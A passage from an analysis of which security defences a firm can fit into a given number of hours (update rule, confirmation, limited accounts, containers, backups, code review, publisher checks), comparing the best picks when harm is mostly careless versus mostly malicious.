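The first five defences are the same whether most harm is careless or malicious, and they take 29 hours. They would cut the expected loss to about 15 units if most harm is careless and about 12 if most is malicious. With only 13 hours, the firm should choose the update rule, confirmation and limited accounts in either case. With some other amounts of time, the best choice depends on the main source of harm. With 3 hours, the firm should choose confirmation if most harm is careless and the update rule if most is malicious. With 23 hours, it should add backups to the 13-hour set if most harm is careless, or containers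 if most is malicious. With 41 hours, it would have time for a sixth defence, which should be reviewing code if most harm is careless and checking publishers if most is malicious.

The result depends on the firm's estimates, and the one for confirmation is the least certain. If the staff stopped reading the prompts, confirmation would prevent nothing, and the update rule would come first under both answers. The other four defences would still be the right choices, because limited accounts and containers reduce all four kinds of harm, the update rule takes only two hours, and backups are the strongest protection against mistakes. Reviewing code and checking publishers come last because each takes 12 hours and helps much in only one or two of the four cases.
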